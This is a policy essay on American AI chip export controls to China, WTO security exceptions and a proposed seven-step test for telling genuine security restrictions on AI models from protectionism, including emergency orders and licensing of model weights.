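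Nobody has real percentages for AI rules, but estimating them is still useful because it makes a critic ask how often a government sincerely concerned about security would have done the same thing. Governments also have mixed motives, so a single provision is easier to judge than a whole policy.

### Consistency and the chip rule of January 2026

A government that fears a danger should treat similar routes to it in similar ways. American chip policy in 2026 often didn't.

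Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse licences to send advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips. The seller has to confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, and describe how the buyer will protect the chips and screen remote users. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment.

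The rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. The Chinese internet company Tencent could therefore hope to get H200 chips for Shenzhen, but would probably fail to get them for Singapore, where American officials could inspect them more easily. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* points out that this stops Chinese companies from using American chips to compete with American cloud providers abroad. The restriction also ensures that the chips go to China, where they can serve sensitive purposes.

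The contrast grew in November, when BIS restricted data centres abroad that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s. It also exempted buyers headquartered in the United States from a separate licence that their foreign competitors need. By then the Commerce Department had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent alone. If those were H200s, which count the same as H100s under the rule, they came to nearly 200 times the threshold.

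The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million AI chips that companies asked to send to China, or about a quarter, according to licensing records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives the period as December 2025 to May 2026 and lists approvals for Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000). These three companies and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. However, the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their chips, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), and it was unclear how many chips had arrived.

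The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. This pressure is more consistent with keeping a political promise than with reviewing each buyer carefully, though an official might also press staff to clear a backlog.

The innocent explanation for the easing is that the best policy changed. Kessler argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controls should evolve with technology and that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have less reason to switch to Huawei's. American buyers had also moved on to newer chips. CNAS opposes the sales, but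 accepts that America's lead in computing power would still widen if American capacity kept tripling every year while exports to China stayed fixed.

This explains the easing fairly well but not the stricter treatment of data centres abroad, because a Chinese company that uses Nvidia chips in Singapore also depends on American technology. Officials could answer that smugglers often work through third countries. That is a good reason for inspections there, but a weaker one for refusing a named company chips it could get at home.

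The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, so different offices may also have had different aims. Inconsistency between two measures doesn't show which one had the commercial motive, because the tightening may have addressed a real danger that officials ignored when they eased restrictions.

### Economic conditions inside a security rule

Another way to examine a rule is to ask which of its conditions would still benefit someone if the danger disappeared. If China became a close American ally, nobody would need to keep H200s away from its army. But two other conditions in the January rule would still help American chip buyers:

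- The seller must certify that exports to China won't delay any order from an American customer or take up factory capacity needed for American orders.
- Exports of each chip to China may not exceed 50% of the amount that American customers have received.

The Council on Foreign Relations traces the supply condition to the GAIN AI Act, a bill meant to give American buyers priority. CNAS doubts that a seller could honestly meet the condition. The H200 comes from the same Taiwanese production lines as Nvidia's better chips, and the manufacturer's chief executive had said that its most advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. Officials would block nearly all sales if they enforced the condition strictly, and would otherwise have wide discretion over whom to favour.

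CNAS estimated the volume cap at the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, more than twice what it expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. It started from Nvidia's sales of about 2 million H200s, of which some 85%, or 1.7 million, went to American customers. It then took half of those American sales, or 850,000, and added AMD's chip. BIS had approved 879,868 chips by May. This is close to the estimate, but that may be a coincidence, since the approvals need not match CNAS's mix of chips.

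The cap is odd because it depends on how many chips American companies buy rather than on what a given number of chips could do in China. If American companies had bought twice as many H200s, Chinese companies could have bought twice as many too. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that the same formula could allow sales of 2.5 million of Nvidia's newer and far more powerful GB300 chips.

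BIS gives a security reason for both conditions. It wants to ensure that China's computing capabilities don't exceed America's, and that exports don't use up factory capacity the United States needs. If security depends on staying ahead, a ratio is a sensible kind of limit, and a chip that an American laboratory cannot buy is a loss to security. This is a good explanation for having a ratio, but not for setting it at 50%. It is less convincing for the supply condition, because that condition protects an American advertising company's orders as fully as a defence laboratory's.

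The 25% charge on these sales is much harder to explain as a security measure. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes an import tariff on certain chips that are not intended for use in the United States. The government can collect it on H200s bound for China when they enter the country for laboratory testing. CNAS regards the tariff as effectively an export fee, and suggests that routing the chips through the United States may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

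The testing has a security purpose, because it confirms that a chip is no more powerful than the licence allows. The payment has no obvious security purpose, since a chip does the same work in China whether or not the government takes a quarter of its price. If the government wanted fewer chips sold, it could lower the cap, although a high price might also discourage some buyers. The tariff suggests that the government wants to raise revenue more than to protect American industry, because it takes money from sales by two American companies.

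### The Affiliates Rule and the 2025 trade deal

On 29 September 2025 BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Without the rule, a listed company could buy controlled goods through a subsidiary with a different name. The rule was in force for six weeks.

On 9 October China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in products from smartphones to electric vehicles. Three weeks later Presidents Trump and Xi reached a deal. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year "in return for" a suspension of the Chinese licensing regime. The law firm ArentFox Schiff noted that this announcement did not come from BIS, the agency that had issued the rule. The White House's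 *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the suspension alongside tariff cuts and Chinese purchases of at least 12 million tonnes of soybeans by the end of the year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026 and committed the bureau to continue evaluating the security interests involved. Just before that date, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. The extension notice contains no results from the evaluation and no security reason for the delay. BIS had still not considered the public comments on the original rule.

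China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, to carry out what the two governments had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Those controls covered dual-use goods, so China was also bargaining with measures of a kind that governments justify on security grounds. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, reports that Chinese experts urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage, advice that applies to Beijing as well.

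A government can trade away a measure that it adopted for sincere security reasons. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their intermediate-range missiles under a 1987 treaty, and nobody took this as evidence that the missiles had served a commercial purpose. Rare earths also matter for security, because weapons makers need them and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. Officials may have judged that access to these supplies did more for American security than controlling subsidiaries.

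The deal does show that they could tolerate the danger from subsidiaries for at least 14 months, but that is better evidence of the size of the danger than of the motive. The rule also does not look protectionist, since it reduced American exporters' sales without shielding them from competitors. A more likely commercial motive, if there was one, was to gain something to trade. Squire Patton Boggs, another law firm, expected as early as November 2025 that the rule might remain a negotiating instrument, because BIS had left room for an extension. Evidence that officials planned to trade the rule away before September 2025 would support this motive much more strongly than the later swap does.

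Bargaining with security rules causes problems even when the motive is sincere. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that changes in American chip policy make planning difficult for partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. A government that has lifted one control in return for trade concessions will also find it harder to persuade these partners that the next one is essential.

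### Who asked for the measure

Companies ask for rules as well as obeying them, and a request that matches what a company sells invites suspicion:

| Company | Request | Main business at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Bans on some Chinese models in the US and its closest allies | Hosted closed models |
| Anthropic, spring 2025 | Tighter controls on chips for China | Hosted closed models |
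| Nvidia, 2025 | Permission to sell more chips to China | Chips |
| Microsoft, Nvidia and more than 200 others, July 2026 | No premature restrictions on open models | Cloud services, chips, software and investment |

In its submission to the White House, OpenAI called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, and compared the risk of relying on it with the risk from Huawei. It proposed that top-tier countries ban Chinese models that violated users' privacy or created security risks such as theft of intellectual property. At the time, DeepSeek's free models were drawing attention away from OpenAI's paid ones. OpenAI later said it was not trying to restrict people's use of DeepSeek, but it wanted foreign data centres that received American chips to avoid risky Chinese technology.

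Anthropic's support for chip controls also suits its business, because the controls hold back Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American developers. Nvidia, which loses sales under the controls, accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about smugglers. Later evidence of large-scale smuggling supports Anthropic on that point, even though the company had a financial interest in the claim.

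Nvidia had an equally clear interest in weaker controls. The January easing followed months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It also followed a Trump–Xi summit, so the timing doesn't show that the lobbying caused it. If the lobbying did cause it, commercial influence weakened a security measure instead of inflating one. Nvidia had stopped the licensed shipments by November 2026, after Beijing restricted imports.

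In an open-weights letter dated 24 July 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia warn against "premature restrictions" and ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. Google, Meta, Amazon and DoorDash signed it, as did OpenAI, which released open models in 2025. Anthropic, which publishes no leading open models, did not sign. The letter never mentions China, so a company could support it and still want bans on Chinese models.

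All of these positions fit the companies' interests, so the fit is only weak evidence of a commercial motive. A company's sincere beliefs about open models could explain both its products and its lobbying. If it thought open models were dangerous, it would probably sell closed ones, and if it thought them safe, it might well give them away.

Requests and decisions that go against a company's commercial interests are more informative. The open-weights letter defends distillation as a widely used technique and opposes sweeping restrictions on it, even though OpenAI had complained that DeepSeek distilled its models. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, which an executive told the Financial Times would cost it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That makes it less likely that its views on China are purely commercial, though the decision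 may also have earned it goodwill in Washington.

### The dispute over regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry uses the rules meant to control it for its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing it through "fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers and that SB 53, the California safety law the company had supported, exempted developers with annual revenue below $500 million.

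The exemption is good evidence against the charge that this law was meant to crush small competitors. It isn't evidence against a similar complaint about other rules, and start-ups that buy a company's models differ from start-ups that build competing ones.

A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to Anthropic's report on the AI-run espionage campaign. He accused people seeking regulatory capture of using dubious studies to regulate open models out of existence. Meta had built its AI strategy around open models, so the accusation was also convenient for him. The AI-assisted attacks of 2026 don't refute the charge of capture, because a company can exploit a danger even when it is real.

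Gupta and Reddie argue that AI rules can come to favour large companies even if every executive is honest. Large companies can afford the reports, secure buildings and outside evaluations that compute thresholds trigger, while small laboratories and public-interest researchers often cannot. If evaluators can reach a model only through its developer, the developer also influences which risks they examine.

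To show capture, a critic would need to connect a company's request to a government action. OpenAI's proposal is weak evidence of this, since the United States had not adopted a general ban on Chinese models by December 2026. Anthropic supported security controls and then had one used against its own products, which also raised suspicions of retaliation.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral and commercial interests can support the same regulation, using the example of American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more illegal alcohol. The bootleggers' profits were a reason to look closely at the laws but did not make the Baptists insincere. In AI, a single company may support a restriction both because it is concerned about security and because it would profit.

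### What trade databases can count

Systematic data would help show whether governments now cite security more often, and whether the measures usually favour domestic companies. The best-known source is Global Trade Alert, which since 2009 has recorded government measures that affect foreign commerce. *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) used its methods and counted more than 2,500 industrial policy measures worldwide in 2023, of which more than two thirds probably discriminated against foreign companies.

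The researchers also recorded the motives that governments gave. Strategic competitiveness was the most common, and national security was among several others becoming more frequent. Governments tended to act in sectors where other governments had already acted. Commercial retaliation would produce this pattern, but so would countries' fear of each other's military progress.

These data record the official reason for each measure, so they cannot show whether that reason is sincere. Counting measures also gives a small subsidy the same weight as a national chip ban. Totals for recent years tend to grow as researchers find measures they had missed, so comparisons between years can mislead. The 2023 figures cover the whole economy and cannot be used to assess AI policy separately.

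Much of the relevant evidence never becomes public. Is-informed letters are private, and the law normally keeps licence applications confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee described its November release as the most detailed in the history of the 2018 export control law, but the release covered only two companies' chips, one destination and six months.

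## How regulators can separate security measures from protectionism

Critics can rarely prove why a government adopted a restriction, because officials keep many of the relevant papers secret and often have several motives. Trade lawyers have faced this difficulty since the 1940s, and they mostly check whether the facts fit the government's stated security reason rather than judge its motive.

### The security exceptions in GATT and GATS

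Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed to limit how they restrict trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods such as chips, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, which probably include cloud computing and hosted AI models. Both generally require a country to treat all other members alike, and the GATT also prohibits most export bans. Each agreement has a security exception. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the text of both exceptions.

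GATT Article XXI lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A member may also take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, provided that the action belongs to one of these groups:

- It relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment.
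- The member takes it in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

GATS Article XIV bis follows the same pattern but refers to services for the military instead of the arms trade. It also requires members to inform the WTO's services council, as fully as possible, of such measures and when they end. The text of Article XXI has no such requirement, so on paper a government must disclose more when it restricts cloud services than when it restricts chips.

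At a 1947 drafting meeting in Geneva, the American delegate warned against a security exception so broad that countries would adopt commercial measures "under the guise of security". The delegate also wanted to allow measures that countries really needed for their security.

### The 2019 ruling on Russian transit bans

No panel interpreted Article XXI until 2019. After relations between Russia and Ukraine broke down in 2014, Russia restricted Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. From January 2016 these goods could enter Russia only from Belarus, with special seals and registration cards, and from July Russia banned the transit of some of them. Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia replied that only Russia could judge its security needs, and the United States, a third party in the case, argued that no panel could rule on such a question.

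The panel rejected both arguments in its report, the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). It decided that the words "which it considers" give a government the final say on some parts of the exception but not on others:

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Does the measure fall into one of the listed groups, such as wartime or emergency measures? | The panel, on the facts |
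| Did the government act during the emergency? | The panel, on the facts |
| What are the country's essential security interests? | The government, in good faith |
| Could the measure plausibly protect those interests? | The panel, with a low bar |
| Is the measure necessary? | The government |

The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict or the threat of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a country. Political and economic disputes don't qualify unless they give rise to military or public-order interests.

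Good faith requires a government to describe its security interests clearly enough to show that they are genuine, and to be more specific the further the situation is from war. A government that relabels a trade interest as a security interest breaks this duty. The measure must also have a plausible connection with the interests described. A panel would reject a measure only if it was "so remote from, or unrelated to" the emergency that it could not plausibly have been meant to protect those interests.

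Russia met this standard while disclosing very little. It described the emergency partly through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country. The panel called Russia's account of its interests "minimally satisfactory" because the UN General Assembly had already recognised the situation as an armed conflict. The panel left it to Russia to decide whether the bans were necessary.

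The European Union had proposed a stricter review. A government would have had to explain why it considered a measure necessary, and the panel would have looked at reasonable alternatives and other countries' interests. Without such a review, a government in a real emergency can choose a ban where an inspection would be enough. *Separating the Political from the Economic* found obvious economic motives behind the Russian restrictions. A protectionist measure may therefore pass if it has some connection with a serious ongoing conflict.

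### The 2022 rulings on steel and Hong Kong goods

In 2018 the Trump administration imposed duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security, and exempted several countries. China complained, and the panel's report, published by the WTO (2022), found that the duties broke American tariff commitments and that the exemptions for Australia, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea discriminated against other countries. According to Jon Johnson's *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, the United States had argued that the oversupply of steel was an emergency in international relations. The panel disagreed. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* notes that the United States lost four such cases over its metal duties in the month the report was published.

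Later in December 2022 another panel ruled on a 2020 American order that goods made in Hong Kong carry a "China" label. The United States had issued the order in response to Beijing's new security law for the territory. Chaisse and Olaoye (2023) explain in *United States—Origin Marking Requirement* that the panel took the human rights concerns seriously but found no emergency. The United States still gave Hong Kong's goods much the same tariff treatment as before, and there was no evidence that any WTO member had broken off relations. Chaisse and Olaoye conclude that the panel set a high threshold.

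On that reasoning, the United States might struggle to justify its AI rules by pointing to tension with China. It has approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers and made a deal over soybeans. That relationship looks more like the Hong Kong case than the Ukrainian one.

The exception for military supplies would suit chip controls better because it requires no emergency. It covers measures "relating to" military supplies, and the 2019 panel noted that these words have elsewhere meant a "close and genuine relationship of ends and means". A ban on selling chips to a Chinese weapons laboratory would easily satisfy this, but a limit on renting them to a carmaker for crash simulations would require some evidence that the carmaker's computing helps the army.

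### Why the rulings are hard to enforce

A country that loses before a panel can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body. While an appeal is pending, the WTO cannot adopt the panel's report or authorise trade retaliation. The Appellate Body has no members because the United States has blocked appointments for years, so an appeal remains pending indefinitely.

The Biden administration used this tactic in January 2023, when it appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body (Monicken (2023), *U.S. appeals national security cases to defunct WTO Appellate Body*). The US Trade Representative's office had already said that the WTO has no authority to review national security issues, a position it said the US had held for more than 70 years (USTR (2022)). The US has since used the same tactic in a dispute over tax credits, as Kanth (2026) reported in February 2026 in *In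 a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to fill the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States says that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers by creating new obligations, and lists 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Some members, including China and the EU but not the United States, have agreed to settle appeals between themselves by arbitration. A dispute between China and the EU could therefore end in a binding ruling on a security exception.

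Trade law would have limited effect on over-securitisation even if every country obeyed the rulings of trade panels. Those panels can reject an invented emergency, but they leave a government to judge whether a milder measure would have worked. Domestic regulators, courts and parliaments can examine that question.

### A test in seven steps

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted guidelines in 2009 for governments that restrict foreign investment on security grounds. Under these guidelines, each country defines its own essential security but should treat similar investors alike, publish its rules, restrict investment no more than necessary, and answer to bodies such as parliaments and courts. Courts in Germany, Canada and the EU use a related method called proportionality review. They ask whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a less restrictive one would work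 as well, and whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

Regulators can combine these ideas into a test for AI restrictions. Suppose a government wants to ban all foreign customers from using a hosted model because it fears that foreign criminals will use it to find flaws in the software that runs water pumps.

1. **A named threat.** Officials should state who might do what to whom, precisely enough that someone could show them to be wrong. "Criminal gangs could use this model to shut down pumping stations" is specific enough, but "strategic competition" is not. Officials can evade this step by naming a threat so broad that almost any rule would address it.
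2. **Evidence of marginal risk.** They need tests that compare the model with tools the gangs already have, with its safeguards set as a real customer would find them. They could cheat by choosing a weak comparison, such as a model from two years ago. A developer could cheat in the other direction by comparing its product with a rival's best model with the safeguards switched off.
3. **A causal link.** Officials have to explain how the ban would prevent an attack. If a gang could open an account with a false address or download an equally capable model, the ban would achieve little. A common evasion is to report closed accounts or refused licences as successes, although neither shows that an attack was prevented.
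4. **The least restrictive effective option.** Officials should list the alternatives and give a reason for rejecting each one. Here they include blocking requests about pump software and checking customers' identities. If even the mildest effective measure would do more harm than it prevents, they should drop it. They can evade this step by comparing the ban only with doing nothing, or by defining the aim as "no foreign access", which only a ban can achieve.
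5. **Equal treatment of equal risks.** If a domestic company's model finds the same flaws, the rule should cover it too. Officials need test results for comparable products and a security reason for every exemption. A protectionist government can use criteria that sound neutral but catch mainly foreign companies, such as where a company has its headquarters.
6. **Reasons and an appeal.** The company needs a written decision that it can answer, and a judge or tribunal with the power to suspend the ban. Officials can avoid this by applying pressure informally, which leaves no decision to challenge, or by withdrawing an order before a judge rules on it.
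7. **An expiry date.** The ban should end on a fixed day unless officials produce fresh evidence for keeping it. Routine renewal defeats the purpose. American presidents have kept the national emergency over Iran in force since 1979 by renewing it every year.

The order prevents officials from using good procedure to justify a pointless rule. A ban with an appeal and an expiry date is still unjustified if the model gives criminals nothing they didn't already have. The amount of evidence required should also depend on how restrictive the measure is, so a registration form would need much less than a ban. Similarly, the 2019 panel expected a fuller explanation from governments whose emergencies were less like war.

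The test does not reveal motives, since a government with sincere security concerns can fail it through carelessness and a protectionist government with good lawyers might pass. But whatever the motive, a rule that treats equal risks equally and is the mildest effective option leaves little room for favouring domestic companies.

### Applying the test to two American measures

The table applies the test to the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and to the November 2026 remote access rule, which restricts the rental of chips abroad by Chinese companies. The table uses only public evidence and marks what remains secret.

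| Step | June order | Remote access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Named threat | Partly met. Officials named foreign military intelligence users but gave Anthropic no details. | Met. Chinese companies could rent chips for AI that supports military and intelligence work. |
| Marginal risk | Not shown. Weaker models found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. **Secret:** the government's own evaluation. | Partly met. Renting gets around chip controls, but officials also approved large chip sales to China. **Secret:** any intelligence on military use of rented chips. |
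| Causal link | Weak. A spy could pose as an American or use another model. | Plausible for data centres abroad, but the rule appears to omit those in the United States. |
| Least restrictive option | Not shown. The order covered every use of both models. **Disputed:** whether Anthropic first refused to fix the bypass. | Mixed. The rule has a size threshold, but the separate requirement for Malaysia and four other countries applies even without Chinese customers. |
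| Equal treatment | Not met. Models with comparable hacking abilities stayed available. | Doubtful. American-owned operators avoid a licence that careful foreign ones need. |
| Reasons and appeal | Poor. The letter gave few reasons, and no court ruled before the order ended. | Better. The rule is public and open to comment, though only since it was issued. **Confidential:** most licence decisions. |
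| Expiry date | None announced, though the order lasted only 18 days. | None. |

Secret evidence could change some of these results. If the government's files showed that a foreign intelligence service was already using Fable to prepare an attack, the June order would do much better on threat and marginal risk, and a shutdown of a few days might have been reasonable. The files would be less likely to explain why officials left comparable models alone. Anthropic argued that if the government treated every narrow bypass this way, developers could hardly release any new models.

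Much of the missing evidence on the November rule, such as waiting times for licences and rates of chip loss, has little to do with spying. The government could publish totals without exposing an informant or a company's contracts. It has a much weaker excuse for withholding these figures than for withholding an intelligence report.

### A power to block releases

Anthropic favours a statutory power to block releases. With that power, officials would no longer have to rely on a law written for exports, and Congress could write the seven steps into the statute. A developer would also know in advance what evidence could stop a release.

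The American government already has something close to licensing, but without those advantages. It developed a framework for reviewing advanced models under the June 2026 executive order but had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether developers could still share models with other governments.

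The EU's AI Act shows that a government can examine models under public rules. RUSI explains that Articles 91 and 92 let the EU's AI Office request documents, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. RUSI also thinks shared standards would benefit developers. A company that negotiates alone with a government soon after a dispute with officials has little power to refuse a demand, and a common standard would give it a rule to cite.

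The objection to a new statute is that officials may use a power more often once they have it. A government could block a domestic start-up's model to please a larger company, or a foreign model to please a domestic one. Brooks would require developers only to have their models tested by outsiders, share the results with government institutes, and explain in writing why they decided to release. For most models that should be enough. These requirements would not stop a developer from publishing the weights after an alarming test result, so the case for a blocking power is strongest for open models with dangerous abilities.

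### Thresholds and independent evaluators

The June executive order uses a classified threshold to decide which models need review. Officials may fear that attackers would use a public threshold to choose which models to steal, or that developers would tune a model to score just below it. They could publish the abilities they test and the score that triggers a review, but keep the individual questions secret, as schools do with exams. Developers would then know, for example, that a model would be reviewed if it completed a simulated attack on a company network without help, but they could not practise on the network used in the test.

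Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* proposes assessing each model separately, with levels of access much like CFG's tiers. Developers would evaluate the risks, supervised by the government or an industry body, which might be lenient towards its own members.

Outside evaluators could reduce that conflict of interest, but they need enough access to do the job. RUSI notes that the EU's code of practice asks developers to provide "appropriate access" without defining it, and that companies hesitate to open their models to the AI Office because it also regulates them. An evaluator who can only send questions through a public website will miss problems that someone with the weights or internal records would find. A statute should specify the minimum access for each kind of test. It should also stop developers from choosing only evaluators who tend to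 give them good results.

Even a fair test has limits. According to RUSI, developers acknowledge that many of their evaluations use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks and that results vary with the software around the model. A regulator should treat one high score as a reason to investigate further and should require more evidence before imposing a long ban.

### Reviewing secret evidence

Governments have good reasons to hide some evidence, such as the identity of an informant inside a hacking group, but they can still let someone independent check it. In some British cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret material and argues for the person affected, though the advocate usually cannot discuss it with that person.

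American courts have required a partial version of this openness. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company ordered to give up wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon, should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. The court did not question the President's decision to block the deal. The same rule would have helped Anthropic in June, when officials gave it only verbal evidence. A written summary would have let its engineers test the claim on the first day.

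An independent reviewer must also hear an opposing argument. The American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has long granted the great majority of requests, and it usually hears only from the government. The high approval rate could mean that the court approves bad requests or that officials avoid submitting weak ones. Its approval would be more convincing if a special advocate argued against the government.

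### Exemptions for research and defence

Restricting a dangerous model can stop people from studying or fixing the danger, as the June order did to Anthropic's Glasswing partners. A standing exemption could have let vetted defenders and safety researchers, including foreign ones who had passed the same checks, keep working while officials investigated.

Such exemptions are easy to abuse if the word "research" is enough to qualify, because a company could describe ordinary product development as a safety study. Officials could instead approve individual projects and require each team to keep the model on secured computers and report any leaks. Theoretical work and research using models that anyone can download would need no approval, because a government would gain little from vetting those researchers.

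### Bernstein and the licensing of model weights

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights may also raise a free-speech problem. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping someone from publishing instead of punishing unlawful publication afterwards. The best-known precedent for software is *Bernstein v. United States*. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it, but the State Department refused the permission that export rules required.

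Bernstein sued and won. According to Lawfare, the district court held that both the paper and the program's source code were speech. In 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed that the licensing system was unconstitutional because it gave officials too much discretion and lacked firm deadlines and proper judicial review. The full appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before it did so. The case has been influential, but it did not settle the law.

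Weights also differ from source code. A programmer can learn from source code how someone solved a problem, but people cannot usefully read weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law against distributing dangerous weights regulates what the weights do, not what they express. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise think that the First Amendment's free speech protection probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, but they describe limits on releasing open models as a form of prior restraint. Thorlin (2026), however, in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path for regulation under recent rulings.

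Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is prudent because a system with those protections is more likely to survive in court, and the protections would limit abuse even if judges decided that weights were not speech.

American courts have developed such protections for other licences. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court set three main conditions. The board had to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, the court had to decide promptly, and the board had to prove that the law did not protect the film. Later rulings also require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence merely because they dislike the applicant.

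Under similar rules, an agency might have 30 days to test an open model. To stop the release, it would have to ask a judge within that time and present evidence that the model has a dangerous ability. If it did nothing, the developer could publish. Current export law gives courts a much smaller role. The 2018 statute exempts most decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, which is one reason a company such as Legion has to argue that officials exceeded their powers.

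These safeguards conflict with proposals to make the developer prove that a model is safe. Publishing weights is also harder to undo than showing a film, so a missed deadline could do more damage. A statute could divide the burden by requiring the developer to supply test results and access to the model before the 30 days began, and requiring the agency to persuade the judge that the results justified a ban. An understaffed agency could ask for a short extension but would have to explain why it needed one.

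### Short orders for emergencies

Officials may object that such a process would be too slow in a crisis. If someone discovered that a popular model helps people break into hospital systems, attackers could be using the method within a day. A regulator who had to gather test results, compare alternatives and hold a hearing would act weeks too late.

The objection is right about the first few days, and a government can meet it by demanding little proof at the start and more as time passes. For example, a statute could set these limits:

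- On the first day, a senior official could suspend the dangerous function immediately after naming the threat, or the whole model if the company could not separate the function from the rest.
- Within three days, the company would get written reasons, and an independent reviewer would get any secret evidence.
- After 14 days, the suspension would end unless a judge extended it on evidence of marginal risk and of why a milder measure would fail.
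- Any longer restriction would have to pass all seven steps.

If these limits had applied to the June order, Anthropic would have received written reasons by 15 June. The government would have had to persuade a judge by 26 June, four days before it withdrew the controls. It might have succeeded if it had good secret evidence. Otherwise, users would have regained access to Fable sooner, and officials would still have had two weeks to get the bypass fixed.

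Emergency orders suit hosted models best because a company can switch these models off and on. For open weights, the orders work only before publication, so early testing matters more because an agency has to identify a dangerous model in time. A judge might also defer to the government on anything involving security, particularly in the first days of an emergency. Officials could try to avoid the deadline by issuing a new order every two weeks, so the statute should forbid a second order based on the same evidence.
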